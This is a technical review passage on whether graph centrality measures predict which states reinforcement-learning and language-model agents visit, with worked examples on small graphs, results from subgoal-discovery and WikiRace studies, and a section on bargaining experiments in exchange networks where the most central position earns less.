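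An agent doesn't need the whole graph to find these peaks. Şimşek and Barto had an agent walk at random for 40,000 steps, built a separate graph from every 1,000 steps, and recorded which states were local peaks on each. A state became a subgoal if it appeared on at least ten of these graphs and was a peak on at least 20% of them. However, they caution that the betweenness score itself can't be estimated reliably from part of the graph.

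Neither publication reports how often the learning agents visited each state. The tasks with random goals would have been nearly ideal for comparing those visits with betweenness, but the curves show only how many steps the agents took.

### Subgoals from learned distances

Building a state graph is impractical when there are very many states or positions vary continuously. In *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead train a neural network to place states in a space where distance reflects how hard it is to get from one to another. They then calculate closeness centrality from these distances.

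The method starts from the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the table of edges and $D$ has each state's degree on its diagonal. Let $\lambda_i$ be the $i$-th smallest eigenvalue of $L$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its eigenvector, which has one entry for each state. State $s$ gets one coordinate from each eigenvector except the first, whose entries are all equal:

$$x_i(s) = \lambda_i^{-1/2}\, \mathbf{v}_i[s] \qquad \text{for } i \ge 2.$$

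With all the eigenvectors included, the distance between two states is proportional to the square root of the commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one to the other and back. Earlier work left out the division by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and Wang and colleagues show that this can make the nearer of two states appear farther from the goal. When they used the distances to give agents extra reward for approaching a goal, agents using the corrected version needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the same performance. They also report that the corrected version finds bottlenecks more accurately, though this result concerns the map rather than the paths agents take.

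Commute times can be worked out by hand for the two rooms of five states. A random walker averages 17.6 steps for a round trip between two ordinary states in the same room, and 61.6 for one between an ordinary state and the doorway. Closeness based on these times ranks the doorway first, followed by the two states beside it. If closeness instead uses the square roots of these times, which are the distances in the learned space, the states beside the doorway rank above it. The distances sum to 11.1 for those states, 11.5 for the doorway and 12.0 for an ordinary state. These sums are within 8% of each other, so closeness based on learned distances understates the doorway's traffic even more than ordinary closeness does.

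### Options that lead away from the centre

The same eigenvectors can also lead to the opposite choice of subgoals. On the five-node line, the entries of $\mathbf{v}_2$ are 0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37 and −0.60, so the most central node has the value zero and the ends have the extreme values. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses an eigenvector to define an artificial reward for moving towards higher or lower entries, and an option that follows $\mathbf{v}_2$ on the line stops at an end. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes covering options, which connect the states at the two extremes of this eigenvector to shorten the time a random walk takes to visit every state.

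To calculate how well this works on the line, suppose an agent starts at a random node, never waits, and is equally likely to choose any available move or option. Nodes it crosses while following an option count as visited.

| Option available | Average moves until the agent has visited all five nodes |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| From any other node to the middle | 20 |
| From either end to the other end | 8.4 |

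The option to the most central node slows exploration because it keeps returning the agent to the middle of the line, away from the ends. The option between the two least central nodes, which are the ends, more than halves exploration time. Faster exploration therefore doesn't show that agents tend to visit an option's subgoal, since the same reasoning would imply that they tend to visit the ends of the line.

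### Useful to reach, or often visited?

The learning curves show that options leading to central states often help an agent learn. They are not evidence that agents trained without such options visit central states often, because the maps from Q-Cut show that a useful subgoal need not be a frequently visited state.

Options also change the visits that centrality is meant to predict. On the five-node line, a random walker spends 25% of its time in the middle. If it also has an option to go to the middle, and uses it as often as any other available move, the share rises to 36%, even though the agent has no goal and has learned nothing. So when agents with doorway options visit doorways often, part of the reason may be that someone gave them an action that leads there.

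The effect should fade with enough training. Klissarov and colleagues note that single actions are always sufficient to represent an optimal policy, so adding options to them doesn't change which routes are optimal. An agent that eventually learns to act optimally therefore ends up on those routes with or without doorway options, apart from ties. Any lasting difference has to come from agents that stop learning earlier or that can use only the options. (How visits shift during training is the subject of the next section.)

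Klissarov and colleagues' survey lists bottleneck discovery as one of eight approaches to learning options from an agent's own experience, alongside empowerment and the eigenvector methods. They judge the approaches by whether they help agents explore, work out which decisions led to a reward, and reuse skills on new tasks, and by whether people can understand the result. They warn that a poorly chosen set of options can slow learning, and that finding good ones takes computation and experience, which is worthwhile only if the options help enough on later tasks. The field still has no agreed account of what makes a good subgoal, and predicting where agents go is not among the purposes they consider.

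### Language-model agents

Researchers have recently returned to betweenness, this time to train agents built on large language models. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (Yuan, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks such as ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household chores by reading and writing text. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to steps that lead to central states.

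Their program builds a state graph from each batch of attempts and merges observations with nearly the same meaning into one node. A state's score is its betweenness multiplied by its similarity to the task description, because a state can be central but irrelevant to the task. If $\hat{A}$ is the credit for the whole attempt, the step into state $s'$ gets

$$\hat{A}\,\big(1 + \beta\,\tilde{I}(s')\big),$$

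before a final rescaling, where $\tilde{I}(s')$ is the state's score scaled to between 0 and 1 and β sets the strength of the effect. The factor works in both directions. A step into a central state earns extra credit in a successful attempt and extra blame in an unsuccessful one, so the method does not simply train agents to seek central states.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced betweenness with three other centrality measures. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that the trained agents completed, for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

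| Centrality used in training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| Eigenvector | 89.5 | 93.8 |
| Degree | 87.2 | 91.5 |
| Closeness | 85.8 | 89.4 |

The centralities rank in the same order for both models, and the gap of about seven points between betweenness and closeness is large compared with the smaller model's variation of 1.1 points across training runs with betweenness. This is the best comparison of centralities on a common task in this line of work. The advantage of betweenness over methods without centrality is less clear. The standard method completed 72.8% of tasks with the smaller model, but a newer method that matches similar histories across attempts reached 92.1%, less than a point below betweenness.

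The table ranks centralities by how much they help training, and a ranking by how well they predict the agents' visits could be different. The graph would also be little use for forecasting those visits, because it contains only states that the agents reached in the latest batch of attempts. A state that no attempt reached has no score, even if it is central in the full environment.

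## Partly trained agents

Training changes an agent's policy and therefore which states it visits, while the state graph stays the same. An untrained agent has no learned preference for one move over another. If training succeeds, the agent follows the optimal routes described in the earlier sections. Most agents are between these two stages, so a centrality measure that fits an agent's visits early in training may not fit them later.

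### Visits before training

If an untrained agent is equally likely to take each available move, it is the random walker mentioned earlier. On a connected graph with two-way edges, its long-run visits to each node are proportional to the node's degree. This is because visit counts that match the degrees don't change as the agent moves. If each node $i$ has $k_i$ visits, where $k_i$ is its degree, and the agent leaves along each of the node's $k_i$ edges with probability $1/k_i$, then each edge is crossed once in each direction on average. Each node therefore gains as many visits as it loses.

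The degrees on the five-node line F–E–D–E–F are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. The agent spends 1/8 of its time at each F and 1/4 at each E and at D. An agent that never waits alternates between the E nodes and the other three, so these shares are averages over two consecutive steps.

The result depends on having one action for each edge. In many gridworlds, the agent has the same four actions in every square, and walking into a wall leaves it where it is. A random agent is as likely to cross from one square to its neighbour as to cross back, so in the long run it visits all squares equally often. On the line, an agent with only the actions "left" and "right" would spend 1/5 of its time at each node. Degree predicts the visits correctly again if each bump into a wall is counted as an edge from the square to itself.

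Irreversible moves matter even more. In the off-switch example, a robot that acts at random eventually switches itself off and stays off. A far-sighted robot with a random reward ends up in "off" only a quarter of the time. Training makes shutdown rarer in that environment, so the untrained robot's final state is a poor predictor of the trained robot's.

### The maximal-entropy random walk

The ordinary random walk makes each step as unpredictable as possible. Ochab (2012), in *Maximal-entropy random walk unifies centrality measures*, compares it with a walk that makes the whole path as unpredictable as possible. Let $\psi_i$ be the eigenvector centrality of node $i$ and λ the largest eigenvalue of the table of edges. The probability of moving from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ is

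$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a path of $n$ steps cancels every $\psi$ except the first and last, leaving $\psi_{\text{end}}/(\lambda^n \psi_{\text{start}})$. All paths of the same length between the same two nodes are therefore equally likely. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (2010) uses this property to characterise the walk.

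Long-run visits to node $i$ are proportional to $\psi_i^2$. If node $i$ has $\psi_i^2$ visits, the traffic from $i$ to $j$ is $\psi_i^2 P_{ij} = \psi_i\psi_j/\lambda$. This equals the traffic from $j$ to $i$, so the visits balance.

On the five-node line, $\lambda = \sqrt{3}$ and the eigenvector centralities are proportional to 1, √3, 2, √3 and 1. Their squares are 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 12, so the walker spends 1/12 of its time at each F, 1/4 at each E and 1/3 at D. From an E, it moves to D with probability 2/3 and to an F with probability 1/3, whereas the ordinary walker is equally likely to go either way. It moves toward the middle more often because more long paths continue from there.

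An agent would learn this walk if its only goal were to keep its route unpredictable. The walk doesn't model an untrained agent, because computing $\psi$ requires the whole graph. Its visits can be much more concentrated than the ordinary walker's. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda et al., 2008) shows that on a lattice with defects, the walker settles in the largest nearly round region that contains no defects.

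Neither walk visits doorways much. In the example of two rooms with five states each, the ordinary walker spends 4.5% of its time in the doorway and the maximal-entropy walker 2.7%. Similarly, in Ochab's comparison of ten measures on computer-generated networks of 200 nodes, the scores based on the ordinary walk formed one group and those based on the maximal-entropy walk formed another, while closeness and betweenness differed from both. Predicting where an agent goes once it has learned to seek distant destinations therefore requires another kind of measure.

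### The successor representation

The successor representation is a table of the discounted visits that an agent can expect to make to each state from each start. If $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under policy π, the table is

$$M^\pi = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (P^\pi)^t = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}.$$

Each row of the table is the visit distribution from one starting state, so an agent that has learned the table can evaluate its policy under a new reward without relearning the environment.

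Two centrality measures have almost the same formula. Katz centrality counts all the walks from a node, with a walk of $t$ steps weighted by $\alpha^t$. If $A$ is the table of edges and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, the scores are

$$(I - \alpha A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

When α is close to 0, the ranking is the same as for degree. As α approaches 1/λ, it becomes the same as for eigenvector centrality, as *Potential gain as a centrality measure* (2020) notes. Dividing each row of $A$ by its sum turns counts of walks into probabilities and gives PageRank, originally used to rank web pages. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) treats both measures as versions of one matrix inverse, each weighting walks differently.

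PageRank describes a walker that follows a random edge with probability γ and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank score is its share of an untrained agent's discounted visits, averaged over all starting nodes. On the five-node line at γ = 0.9, the shares are 0.131 for each F, 0.247 for each E and 0.243 for D. The E nodes score slightly higher than D because an agent that starts at an F always moves to an E first.

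The same formula is exact for a trained agent if the agent's policy replaces the random walk, but this requires knowing the policy. The shares can change a lot even on a simple graph like the line. As γ approaches 1, an untrained agent's shares approach 1/8 at each end of the line and 1/4 at each node in between, while the shares of optimal agents that stay at random destinations approach 1/5 at every node.

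### From wandering to shortest paths

Betweenness based on randomized shortest paths covers the stages between random and optimal behaviour with a single parameter. Kivimäki and colleagues give each path $\wp$ from $s$ to $t$ the probability

$$P(\wp) = \frac{P^{\text{ref}}(\wp)\, e^{-\beta c(\wp)}}{\mathcal{Z}_{st}},$$

where $P^{\text{ref}}(\wp)$ is the path's probability under a random walk, $c(\wp)$ is its total cost and $\mathcal{Z}_{st}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β is an inverse temperature. At β = 0 the traveller wanders at random until it reaches its destination, and as β grows it concentrates on the cheapest paths. A node's score is the expected number of visits, summed over all starts and destinations.

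Kivimäki and colleagues found that, at the random end, these visits are exactly proportional to the long-run visits of a walker with no destination, even though these walkers stop when they reach theirs. On graphs with two-way edges, the visits are therefore proportional to degree. At the other end, the score becomes a version of ordinary betweenness.

If every move costs 1, all the scores can be calculated from an untrained agent's successor representation with $\gamma = e^{-\beta}$. Write $z_{si}$ for its entry for start $s$ and state $i$. The expected visits to $i$ on a trip from $s$ to $t$, leaving out the arrival at $t$, are

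$$\left(\frac{z_{si}}{z_{st}} - \frac{z_{ti}}{z_{tt}}\right) z_{it}.$$

The table applies this method to the two rooms with a doorway. Each extra move multiplies a path's weight by $e^{-\beta}$. The results are calculated from the definitions and are not published figures.

| $e^{-\beta}$ | Average moves per trip | Visits to the doorway | Visits to each state beside it | Visits to each other room state |
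|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 34.9 | 4.5% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 17.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 20.4% | 20.2% | 4.9% |
| 0 (optimal) | 2.3 | 23.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% |

Degree ranks the doorway last and betweenness ranks it first. When the agent's trips still take more than three times as many moves as necessary, the doorway already gets more visits than the ordinary room states, so degree no longer gives the right order. In this model, betweenness identifies the busy region long before the doorway becomes the most visited state, which happens only when the agent is close to optimal.

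The busiest places at intermediate temperatures can also differ from those at both extremes. Kivimäki and colleagues calculated the scores for the streets of Lower and Midtown Manhattan. Shortest paths concentrate on Broadway, which cuts diagonally across the grid. As β falls, the highest scores move to FDR Drive on the eastern shore, where there are few alternative streets. At β = 0, the scores depend only on how many streets meet at each junction.

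### What the temperature assumes about errors

A traveller of this kind is a reasonable model of a half-trained agent, because it tends to head for its destination but makes mistakes. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest it for agents that do not know the best route, among other kinds of agent. The formula is also justified because it gives the path distribution with the lowest expected cost among all those that differ from a random walk by a given amount.

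However, this optimality is also a strong assumption about errors. If a random walker would take two paths equally often, their relative probabilities depend only on their true costs. Higher-cost mistakes are therefore rarer, and β is the same everywhere in the graph. An agent that is still learning does not know the true costs. In the ten-move corridor from the previous section, a Q-learning agent that has completed five trips has learned the last five moves but still moves at random in the first half, so no single value of β describes both halves.

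The model also assumes that every trip eventually arrives. Errors can delay the traveller but never make it fail.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent doesn't know about some of its options. The agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions to choose from. At the start, half of them lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random has practically no chance of finding the actions that lead to the third and fourth final states.

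On paper, the right state is better because it has three outcomes and the left state has only two. An agent that has not found the rare actions can choose between two outcomes on the left but gets the same one every time on the right. To measure what such an agent can achieve, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in POWER with the best policy that the agent knows. They write $\text{pol}(R,\gamma)$ for the policy it would use for reward $R$ and discount rate γ. For γ below 1, suboptimal POWER is

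$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that the agent moves to from $s$. The average is over rewards and over any chance in the policy and the environment.

They describe three stages of learning. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the results are as follows.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER at the left state | POWER at the right state | Chance of going left |
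|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

The last column follows from counting final states. In the second stage, the agent has learned to reach three final states, two of which are on the left. In the third, it has learned to reach all five, and still only two are on the left. Its chance of going left therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then falls to 2/5. A model in which behaviour moves steadily from random to optimal would miss the rise, because it would keep the chance between 1/2 and 2/5. A score computed from the state graph alone would be the same at all three stages.

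### Agents that can process little information

A different model of limited agents makes some of the least central states important. *A space of goals* computes policies for agents that pay for information as well as for steps. The information cost is high when an agent's actions in a state differ from its usual mix of actions on the way to the same goal. The agent minimises

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{information cost} + \text{expected number of steps}.$$

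With randomized shortest paths, an agent that makes no effort wanders at random, but here it uses the same mix of actions everywhere, which can mean walking in one direction until it hits a wall.

In one set of results, the agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid with diagonal moves and a goal in one corner. At β = 100 it is nearly optimal and spends about 20% of its travelling time on the square diagonally next to the goal. Many routes are equally short, and the agent chooses those that need the least information. Every optimal route spends 24% of the travelling time on the three squares next to the goal, so this preference mainly affects which of the three the agent uses.

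At β = 0.07, corners become useful stopping points. *A space of goals* looks for intermediate squares where a trip can be split in two without raising its total cost by more than 5%, and corners appear most often. In one example, an agent heading for a square near the middle lowers its total cost by 19% when it goes to a corner first, because the walls stop it from overshooting. Corners have the fewest neighbours and the lowest closeness on this grid, and their betweenness is zero.

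These results come from computed policies, not from agents that learned by trial and error. The corner figures count efficient ways to split a trip, not visits. They depend on walls being harmless, since walking into one uses up only a step, and the calculation leaves out the memory needed to track which part of the trip the agent is on. But the results show that a limited agent need not behave like a noisy shortest-path traveller.

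### Curiosity-trained networks

None of the studies discussed here correlates centrality with trained agents' visits under random goals, whether the agents are goal-conditioned, curiosity-driven or based on language models. Some do compare trained agents with simple rules based on centrality.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity* (2023), Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues trained neural networks to explore random graphs of 50 nodes. Each agent visited ten different nodes. One reward counted the gaps (loops of edges that triangles do not fill in) in the part of the graph the agent had visited, and the other measured how far a description of that part could be compressed. For each of four types of graph, the researchers used 100 graphs for training and ten new ones for testing.

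They compared the trained agents with three rules, which choose the available node with the highest degree, the one with the lowest degree, or a random one. The table gives the average total reward on two types of graph. In a random geometric graph, edges join nodes that are close together in space. In a Barabási–Albert graph, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges.

| Reward | Graph | Trained network | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Random |
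|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Random geometric | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Gaps | Barabási–Albert | 21.97 | 2.57 | 3.93 | 7.59 |
| Compression | Random geometric | 9.27 | 8.93 | 7.86 | 8.61 |
| Compression | Barabási–Albert | 8.56 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 6.93 |

When the reward is for compression, moving to the highest-degree node earns nearly as much as the trained network does, but when the reward is for finding gaps on the same kinds of graph, it earns less than choosing at random. An agent trained to find gaps therefore can't be following degree closely. An agent trained on compression might be, but two agents can earn similar rewards by visiting different nodes, and Patankar and colleagues do not report how often their agents visited nodes of each degree.

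They also used the trained networks to change PageRank, replacing its random steps with steps that the networks rated highly, and tested how well the scores predicted people's next choices. Combining ordinary PageRank with both kinds of curiosity improved predictions by 7.9% for films, 9.6% for books and 32.2% for Wikispeedia, a version of the Wikipedia link-clicking game described earlier. The combined score had more parameters to tune than ordinary PageRank, but the test used only choices left out of the tuning. A centrality measure can evidently predict an agent's moves better when the steps it assumes are more like the agent's own.

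### Language models and people on Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on a similar game with a much larger graph of 549,232 Wikipedia pages, in which every page is reachable from every other. At each step, the model receives the target, the pages it has visited and the titles of up to 50 links, and chooses one link. It has 30 steps to reach the target.

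The best model tested, Gemini 3.1, reached 96% of targets that were three or four clicks away, 70% at five or six clicks and 29% at seven or eight. When it succeeded, it took on average 1.5, 3.0 and 5.8 more steps than necessary, respectively. Models often got stuck in loops after a wrong turn. The randomized shortest paths framework can represent the extra steps but not the failures, because all its paths reach their destination.

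Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning of two earlier models in 18 games each. In 72% of its games, Gemini 3 described a strategy of first moving to broad, highly connected pages, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 94%. This suggests the models visit pages of high degree early in a trip, but the percentages measure stated strategies, not visits.

The set-up may also favour such pages. If a page has more than 50 links, the program shows the model only the 50 that lead closest to the target. About 71% of pages have fewer than 50 links, so this mostly affects the hubs, where the program removes the least useful links before the model chooses. The model's state graph therefore changes with the target, and centrality computed on the full link graph would not describe the choices it had.

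A simple opponent in such a game would be an agent that always clicks the link to the most central page. *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) includes a strategy that chooses the link with the highest betweenness and ignores the target. On the five-node line, an agent using this strategy would go to the middle and then move back and forth between D and an E forever. So even an agent that follows betweenness at every step can fail to visit nodes in proportion to their betweenness.

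People's routes give some idea of how much a goal weakens the effect of degree. Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, analysed 70,770 Wikispeedia games on a graph of 4,592 articles. For each of 815 busy articles, they measured how quickly different players' routes spread out after leaving it or came together before reaching it, and they did the same for four kinds of random walker. An article's degree explained 51% to 71% of the variation in branching for the walkers but only 24% to 36% for people.

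The comparison provides little evidence about agents with partial knowledge of their goal. One of the four walkers favoured links whose titles resembled the target's, but it barely used the target, since its choices were 99.6% as unpredictable as choosing links uniformly at random. Bertics and colleagues also measured branching rather than visits, and a frequently visited article can have little branching if nearly everyone takes the same next link.

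The games of Ziomek and colleagues come close to what a direct test would need, because each model plays many games with different starts and targets. One could count how often a model visits each page and compare the counts with the page's degree and with its betweenness, calculated over the same start-target pairs. A fair test would show the model all the links on every page, or recompute the scores using only the links it saw. It would also have to include failed games, since a model that loops for 20 steps adds many visits to a few pages that may be on no shortest path.

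## Exchange networks in which the most central position earns less

In the networks so far, something such as an agent or a payment moves from node to node. Sociologists also study exchange networks, in which the nodes are people and an edge joins two people who may bargain with each other. In one exchange network with the same shape as the five-node line, the person in the middle earned less than the people on either side. If central states had a similar disadvantage, centrality scores would mislead forecasters.

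### Three people competing for two deals

In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*, Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1983) had people bargain in a five-person network and simulated bargaining in networks of 5, 7, 10 and 13 people. Bonacich (1987) describes their rules and results in *Power and Centrality*. Some pairs could divide 24 points and others only 8. Each person could make at most one deal per round.

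In the five-person network, the links worth 24 points form the line F–E–D–E–F. D is the most central position by closeness and betweenness, and agents with random destinations visit it most often (with probability 0.8, compared with 0.7 for E and 0.4 for F). But people in position E earned the most, averaging 13.97 points in deals with D and 15.43 in deals with F, where an even split would give each side 12. That left D with 10.03 points per deal and F with 8.57. In the simulation of the same network, E averaged 16.96 with D and 17.94 with F.

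Every 24-point deal on the line includes an E, because D and the Fs have no 24-point links with one another. The two Es can make one deal each, so D and the two Fs compete for two deals and one of them goes without. Suppose an E and its F have been splitting the points evenly while D was left out. D can offer that E 13 points. If E accepts, F is left with an 8-point deal at best, so in the next round F offers 14, and E gains even if it never asks for more.

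A person's position in a network can affect what they earn even when nobody knows the network's shape. *On Network Theory* (Borgatti and Halgin, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by Cook and Emerson with three people connected in a line. The middle person got the best deals, although nobody had been shown the network.

In the three larger networks, D has 24-point links to three Es, and each E has one, two or three Fs of its own. The table orders the simulations by the number of positions, counting D and the Fs, that are left without a 24-point deal when every E makes one.

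| People in the network | Left without a 24-point deal | E's average from D | E's average from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 10 | 4 of 7 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 | 7 of 10 | 19.34 | 20.00 |

E's profit rises with the share of partners left out, as expected if exclusion is the cause. In the largest network, F keeps only 4 points per deal, the same as in an even split of an 8-point deal.

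The simulated profits probably overestimate what people would earn. On the five-person line, the simulated E earned 4.96 points more than an even split when trading with D, while the human E earned only 1.97 more. These results include human data only for that network. But among both people and simulated bargainers, E did better than D and F, and it did better against F than against D.

### A centrality measure that can change sign

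Cook and colleagues call links positively connected if exchange on one depends on exchange on others, and negatively connected if exchange on one rules out exchange on others. A communication network is positively connected, because a person has to receive a message before passing it on. The bargaining network is negatively connected, because a deal with F uses up E's only deal of the round.

Bonacich's measure covers both cases with one parameter, β:

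$$\mathbf{c} = \alpha\,(I - \beta R)^{-1} R\,\mathbf{1} = \alpha\left(R\mathbf{1} + \beta R^2\mathbf{1} + \beta^2 R^3\mathbf{1} + \dots\right).$$

Here $R$ is the table of links, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and α only sets the scale. The entries of $R\mathbf{1}$ are the degrees, those of $R^2\mathbf{1}$ count walks of two steps, and so on. The sum converges if |β| is less than the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of $R$, so on the five-person line |β| must be below 0.577. With α = 1, each position's score is its degree plus β times the sum of its neighbours' scores.

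| β | D (middle) | E (next to end) | F (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.92 | 6.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

When β is positive, the measure gives the same ranking as Katz centrality, and one can read its scores as counts of messages. Suppose D tells both neighbours some news, and everyone who hears it passes it on to each of their contacts (including the one it came from) with probability 0.4. D's message then leads to 6.92 transmissions on average, compared with 6.15 for a message from E.

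A negative β reverses the effect of having well-connected neighbours. D and E both have two links, but four two-step walks start at D and only three at E. The extra walk raises D's score when β is positive but lowers it when β is negative, because D's partners have more alternatives to dealing with D. E then scores higher, partly because its neighbour F has nobody else to make a 24-point deal with.

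E scores exactly −β/(1 − 3β²) higher than D on the line, so E ranks first for every negative β in the allowed range and D for every positive one. The data therefore support the choice of sign but barely constrain the size of β. They are also a weak test of the measure, since Bonacich designed it to account for these results.

The seven-person network is harder for the measure, which ranks D first even when β is negative, although E earned the most in the simulation. D has three links, each E has two and each F has one. The numbers of two-step walks from these positions are 6, 4 and 2, exactly twice the numbers of links, and the counts keep doubling with each further step. The scores therefore stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 whatever the value of β.

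Bonacich deals with this by letting the Fs contribute to the scores of the Es but not the other way round, which sets every F's score to zero. He calls this an "ad hoc solution". It works only when β is below −1/3, where E's score overtakes D's. At β = −0.3 the scaled scores are 1.41 for D and 1.29 for E, and at −0.4 they are 1.05 and 1.40. Someone who did not already know the simulated profits would have had no reason to remove the Es' contributions to the Fs or choose such a β.

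In the thirteen-person network, degree alone correctly ranks E above D, because each E has four 24-point links and D has only three. Ranking these two positions doesn't require a negative β.

### Odd and even paths

Network exchange theory handles the seven-person network without a repair. Markovsky, Willer and Patton introduced its main score, the graph-theoretic power index, in 1988. In the notation of Zoo of Centralities' *Graph theoretic power index GPI*, the score of position $i$ is

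$$c_{GPI}(i) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{k-1} m_{ik},$$

where $m_{ik}$ is the number of paths of length $k$ that start at $i$ and don't share any other position. Paths of odd length add to the score and paths of even length subtract from it. A partner is an advantage, a partner's alternative partner is a disadvantage, and someone who might draw that alternative partner away is an advantage again.

On the five-person line, E has two paths of length one, one of length two and one of length three, so its score is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. D has two paths of length one and two of length two, so its score is 0. F has one path of each length from one to four, so its score is also 0. Each type of position has the same score in the seven-person network as on the line, so the index correctly ranks E first there too.

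However, the index treats D and F as equally weak. Bonacich points out that E earned less from D than from F in the experiment and in all four simulations, which suggests that D is somewhat stronger than F. His measure gives the right order on the line when β is between −0.5 and 0, although D's score in that range is always twice F's, the same ratio as their degrees.

*Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks* (Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues, 1996) explains how the theory classifies networks. In strong-power networks, the favoured people can keep improving their terms until they get nearly everything. In weak-power networks, their advantage is self-limiting, and in equal-power networks nobody has an advantage. The five-person line is a strong-power network.

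The classification also shows that D's disadvantage does not come from being in the middle. In a line of three, the middle person is strong. In a line of four, all positions have an index of 1, and the two inner people have only a weak advantage. In a line of seven, the middle person is strong again, as are the two people next to the ends. Bonacich's measure gives a similar result for the line of seven. At β = −0.4, the unscaled scores from the end to the middle are 0.41, 1.48, 0.89 and 1.28, so the middle person ranks second, well above the neighbours on either side. A rule that the most central person earns less would therefore fail if Cook and colleagues' line had one more person at each end.

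Another part of the theory is the probability that each person gets a deal if everyone chooses among their possible partners at random. Lovaglia and colleagues report a probability of 1 for E and 0.69 for F on the five-person line. The same calculation gives 0.625 for D, the most central person. With random choice, D is therefore left out most often, in 37.5% of rounds, even though D earned more per deal than F did.

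The index has also needed repairs. In 1995, Noah Friedkin found a five-person network that it could not classify. In this network, B can deal with everyone else, namely A, D and two people called C. A can deal only with B, while each C can deal with B or D. The theory assumed that people prefer partners with a lower index. D's index was lower than B's, so both Cs chose D, which split the network into the pair A–B and the line C–D–C. In the separate parts, D had the higher index, so the Cs now preferred B, and the calculation kept repeating without settling.

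Markovsky and colleagues then assumed that people with no equal or weaker partner available will deal with any stronger one. This resolved Friedkin's example, but other networks raised similar problems, and the final procedure needed seven more rules. Its results matched those of a method based on the probability of being included in a deal, for all networks of up to six people and for the 105 seven-person networks that Lovaglia and colleagues had checked. This agreement does not guarantee that people will bargain as either method predicts, particularly since the same researchers developed both.

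For weak-power networks, the theory also predicts exact profits. Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, tested three versions of it on data from eight such networks, in which undergraduates usually divided 24 points and made one deal per round. The simplest version was the most accurate. For the line of four, it predicts that an inner person gets 13.5 points in a deal with the person at the end, and the observed average was 13.65 in an early period and 13.50 in a late one. In this network, the more central people do earn more.

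Emanuelson also checked whether more links bring more points to positions that are certain to get a deal. In three networks, she compared two such positions that differed in relative degree, which is a position's share of the links held by the two sides of a deal. The position with the higher relative degree earned significantly more in only one network (13.72 points against 12.91). Having more partners seems to add little when a deal is already certain.

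### What the network leaves undecided

Game theorists analyze this problem using the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by making deals among themselves. For a single round on the five-person line, the core contains only one outcome. Any linked pair can earn 24 points, and the whole group can earn 48. If one E trades with its F and the other E trades with D, those four can take all 48 points, leaving nothing for the second F. The same argument applies to D and the first F, so all three must get zero and each E gets 24.

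That is far from the 13.97 and 15.43 points that people in position E earned. In *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, Whitmeyer (1997) objects that the single-round core is unsuitable when people bargain over many rounds. Two people who could always count on making a deal with each other would have stopped dealing with anyone else, so they would have no outside competition. On the line of three, for instance, the middle person has to deal with both ends from time to time to keep them competing.

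Whitmeyer proposes a different core for repeated bargaining. On the five-person line, D and the two Fs could each sit out one round in three. Only two would then play in any round, and neither would have to outbid a third. They could demand up to 24 points in each round they play, or 16 per round averaged over all rounds. The Es could get anything from 0 to 24 per round. This core includes the results of the experiment, but also outcomes in which D earns more than E.

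A range this wide is almost certain to be right, but it is not much use as a forecast. It does show that D and the Fs can escape competition by acting together. Borgatti and Halgin describe unions in the same way, since workers who depend on one employer are weak only as long as the employer can make them compete with each other. In the experiment, E averaged more than an even split, so if D and the Fs tried taking turns, they did not do it well enough to remove E's advantage.

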